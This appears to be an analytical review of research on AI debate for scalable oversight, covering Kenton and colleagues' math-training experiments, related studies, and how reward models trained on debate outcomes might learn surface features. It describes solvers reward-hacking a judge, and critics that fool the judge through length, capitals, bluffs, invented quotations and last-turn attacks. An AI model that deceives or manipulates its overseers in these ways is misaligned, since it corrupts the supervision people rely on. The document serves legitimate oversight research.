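The debate runs differed from the baseline in more than the use of debate. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in these runs to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly will take longer to discover how to fool the judge. Slower learning less obviously explains the higher peak, but a baseline run at the same reduced rate would help settle the matter. The researchers also acknowledge that they somewhat overstated the statistical confidence in the higher peak by treating several solutions to one problem as independent.

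A second experiment used a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weak judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with only a critique. Adding a rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge.

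Two attempts to help the judge without a critic failed. Splitting solutions into short numbered steps lowered accuracy. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Ordinary reward models may have the same problem, since their training labels usually come from the same kind of comparison.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the problems. On this smaller set, the gap between training and held-out rewards was large when the reward was based on true answers, but much smaller when it was based on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a trick which fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, a policy could learn from a few prompts to exploit a preference for an assured tone, and then do the same on all the others.

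### The critic's length and emphasis

The judge still had weaknesses after the critic was added, and the critic learned to exploit them too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it.

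The word limits prevented the collapse but didn't make the critic honest. It pointed out real gaps, such as skipped steps, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the critic using bold type and capitals, and demanding that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Against the weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge, but it still learned to attack almost everything because its reward depended only on winning.

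Lamparth and colleagues define relocation as a drift in the surface features of the policy's responses, but here the exploitation moved to another role. Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly accept this, because developers keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty, and they don't mind if the critic lies as long as the solver's answers are correct.

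A dishonest critic can still leave the solver with an incentive to be right. Suppose the judge would accept 90 per cent of correct solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones after an honest critique, and that capitals and bluffs turn 30 per cent of those acceptances into rejections, whatever the solution. The rates fall to 63 and 14 per cent. The judge rejects many more correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns 0.49 more on average than a wrong one. If the bluffs worked every time, every solution would earn zero and the solver would learn nothing, which may be what happened when the critiques had no limit.

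Bluffs do more harm if they work better against some solutions than others. A critic that wins by complaining about skipped steps gives the solver a reason to write out every step, needed or not. The solver and the critic also share weights, so the deployed model keeps what it learned from writing critiques, even if the critiques themselves are discarded. Kenton and colleagues saw the solver adopt bold type, capitals and accusations in its rebuttals to the critic. Late in debate training, they didn't see the baseline's tricks in the solver's first answers, although the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

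In a 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, another team also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The results fit the calculation. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy still rose, and with the weaker judge it rose further than without a critic.

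The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on whether debate protects the judge, though debate led to better solutions in both. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the other team's easier problems, most of which the starting policy could already solve. The other team also set no limit as tight as 150 words and reported only one run per setup.

The drawbacks of the word limit are harder to determine. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy. A sentence or two is often enough to identify a wrong step in a competition problem. A subtle flaw in a research proposal or in hours of work by a coding agent could take much longer to explain, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit would block that kind of critique. The remaining gap to training on true answers might also come partly from the limit, but the researchers could not test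 this because the critic dominated without one.

The word limit is a remedy for one surface feature, length, but the critic does not seem to have used bold type and capitals as a substitute for it. The critic became more aggressive and used more emphasis at 150 words than at lower limits, so the extra room seems to have encouraged both.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. But in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic gave almost all the benefit. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then applied best-of-N selection to either the solutions or the critiques. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score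 alone made them less accurate. Adding a critique prevented this, and choosing the critiques hardest on the solution made no clear difference.

Selecting the best of 10 or 20 solutions is weak optimization compared with a full training run, so the solutions may not have been optimized enough to make a fixed critic fail. The tests also covered only 28 questions. On formal proofs, letting the solver reason at greater length helped more than debate did, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit of an opponent comes from more computation.

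### When the reward model never sees the critique

In all these training experiments, the judge had the critique in front of it. A reward model trained on debate outcomes doesn't. If the outcome v is 1 when the judge accepts a response and 0 when it rejects it, the most accurate prediction from the response alone is

prediction(x, y) = average of v over the debates that could follow response y to prompt x

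This average is useful if the reward model can detect the flaw a critic would have pointed out. Otherwise, the model has to average over all the responses it can't distinguish.

Suppose half the solutions to some problems are short and half are long. Calculation slips that the reward model can't detect spoil 40 per cent of the short ones and 20 per cent of the long ones. A judge without a critic misses the slips and accepts every solution. With a critic, the judge rejects 90 per cent of the spoiled solutions and still accepts all the sound ones.

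| | Short, sound | Short, spoiled | Long, sound | Long, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepted in live debate | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Predicted by a reward model trained on the debates | 64% | 64% | 82% | 82% |

The debate verdicts do not depend on length, but the reward model trained on them learns to use it, because length is the only sign of a mistake it can detect. Verdicts from the judge alone would have been less accurate, but they would not have trained the reward model to prefer long solutions. More accurate labels can therefore make a reward model rely on a surface feature when less accurate labels would not. This is the access problem described earlier, and the evidence the reward model lacks here is the critique.

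If the policy learns to write long solutions without making fewer mistakes, the reward model will keep rewarding length, whereas a live critic would still find the mistakes.

Some of the benefit of debate should carry over to the reward model. If a critic stops the judge from accepting wrong answers because they sound confident, the labels no longer favour confidence and the reward model has less label bias to learn. Debate outcomes can also teach the reward model to look for flaws it can detect but would otherwise have ignored. But if capitals in a critique often lead the judge to reject a certain kind of solution, the reward model will learn to score that kind of solution lower.

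No published experiment seems to have trained a reward model on debate outcomes, shown it only the responses and then optimized a policy against it. The closest case is *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), which trained small classifiers to enforce rules, such as whether a chatbot's reply contains health advice. A language model wrote an example to fit a chosen label, an advocate defended the label, and two judges debated it for up to two rounds. The system kept the example only if both judges came to agree with the label. The classifiers saw only the text to be classified, without the arguments. They reached an accuracy of 0.85 on examples labelled by people, compared with 0.58 after training on unchecked examples.

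Debate can therefore improve a model that never sees the debate. But the system rewrote examples that failed, so the debates changed the texts as well as filtering the labels. They also removed cases on which the judges could not agree. The text usually contains everything needed to apply these rules, and no policy was trained to get past the classifiers.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) trains language models directly on the answers that win a majority vote after a debate, without a reward model. On two sets of mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. The result again shows that a model can learn the outcome of a debate, but not that it could score someone else's answers under pressure. According to Kenton and colleagues, Lang, Huang and Li instead trained the weak supervisor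 itself on material that strong debaters had produced, in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). A supervisor trained on debate transcripts can learn from the arguments, which a reward model trained only on outcomes cannot do.

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the reward model's task is at least possible in mathematics. They trained the critic to say whether a solution was correct, using the true answers as labels, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, given only the question and the solution. However, the critic was a strong model that could reason at length before answering, and the solver it judged was not learning to fool it. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

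Developers could also compromise by giving a low-compute reward model a fresh critique of every response. Arcadia Alignment's judge worked much like this, since it read the solution and the critique and gave its score in a single step, without reasoning. This requires only one critique per response, which takes far less compute than a full debate with 25 calls, but it exposes the reward model to whatever tricks the critic learns.

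Researchers could run a direct test on the mathematics problems used by Kenton and colleagues. They could train one reward model on the judge's unaided verdicts, another on verdicts after debate, and a third on the same debate verdicts with the critique as an extra input, then optimize a policy against each and compare the policies' accuracy on the hidden answers. If the third policy did better than the first but the second did not, the benefit of debate would come from having the critique present each time, and better labels alone would not provide it.
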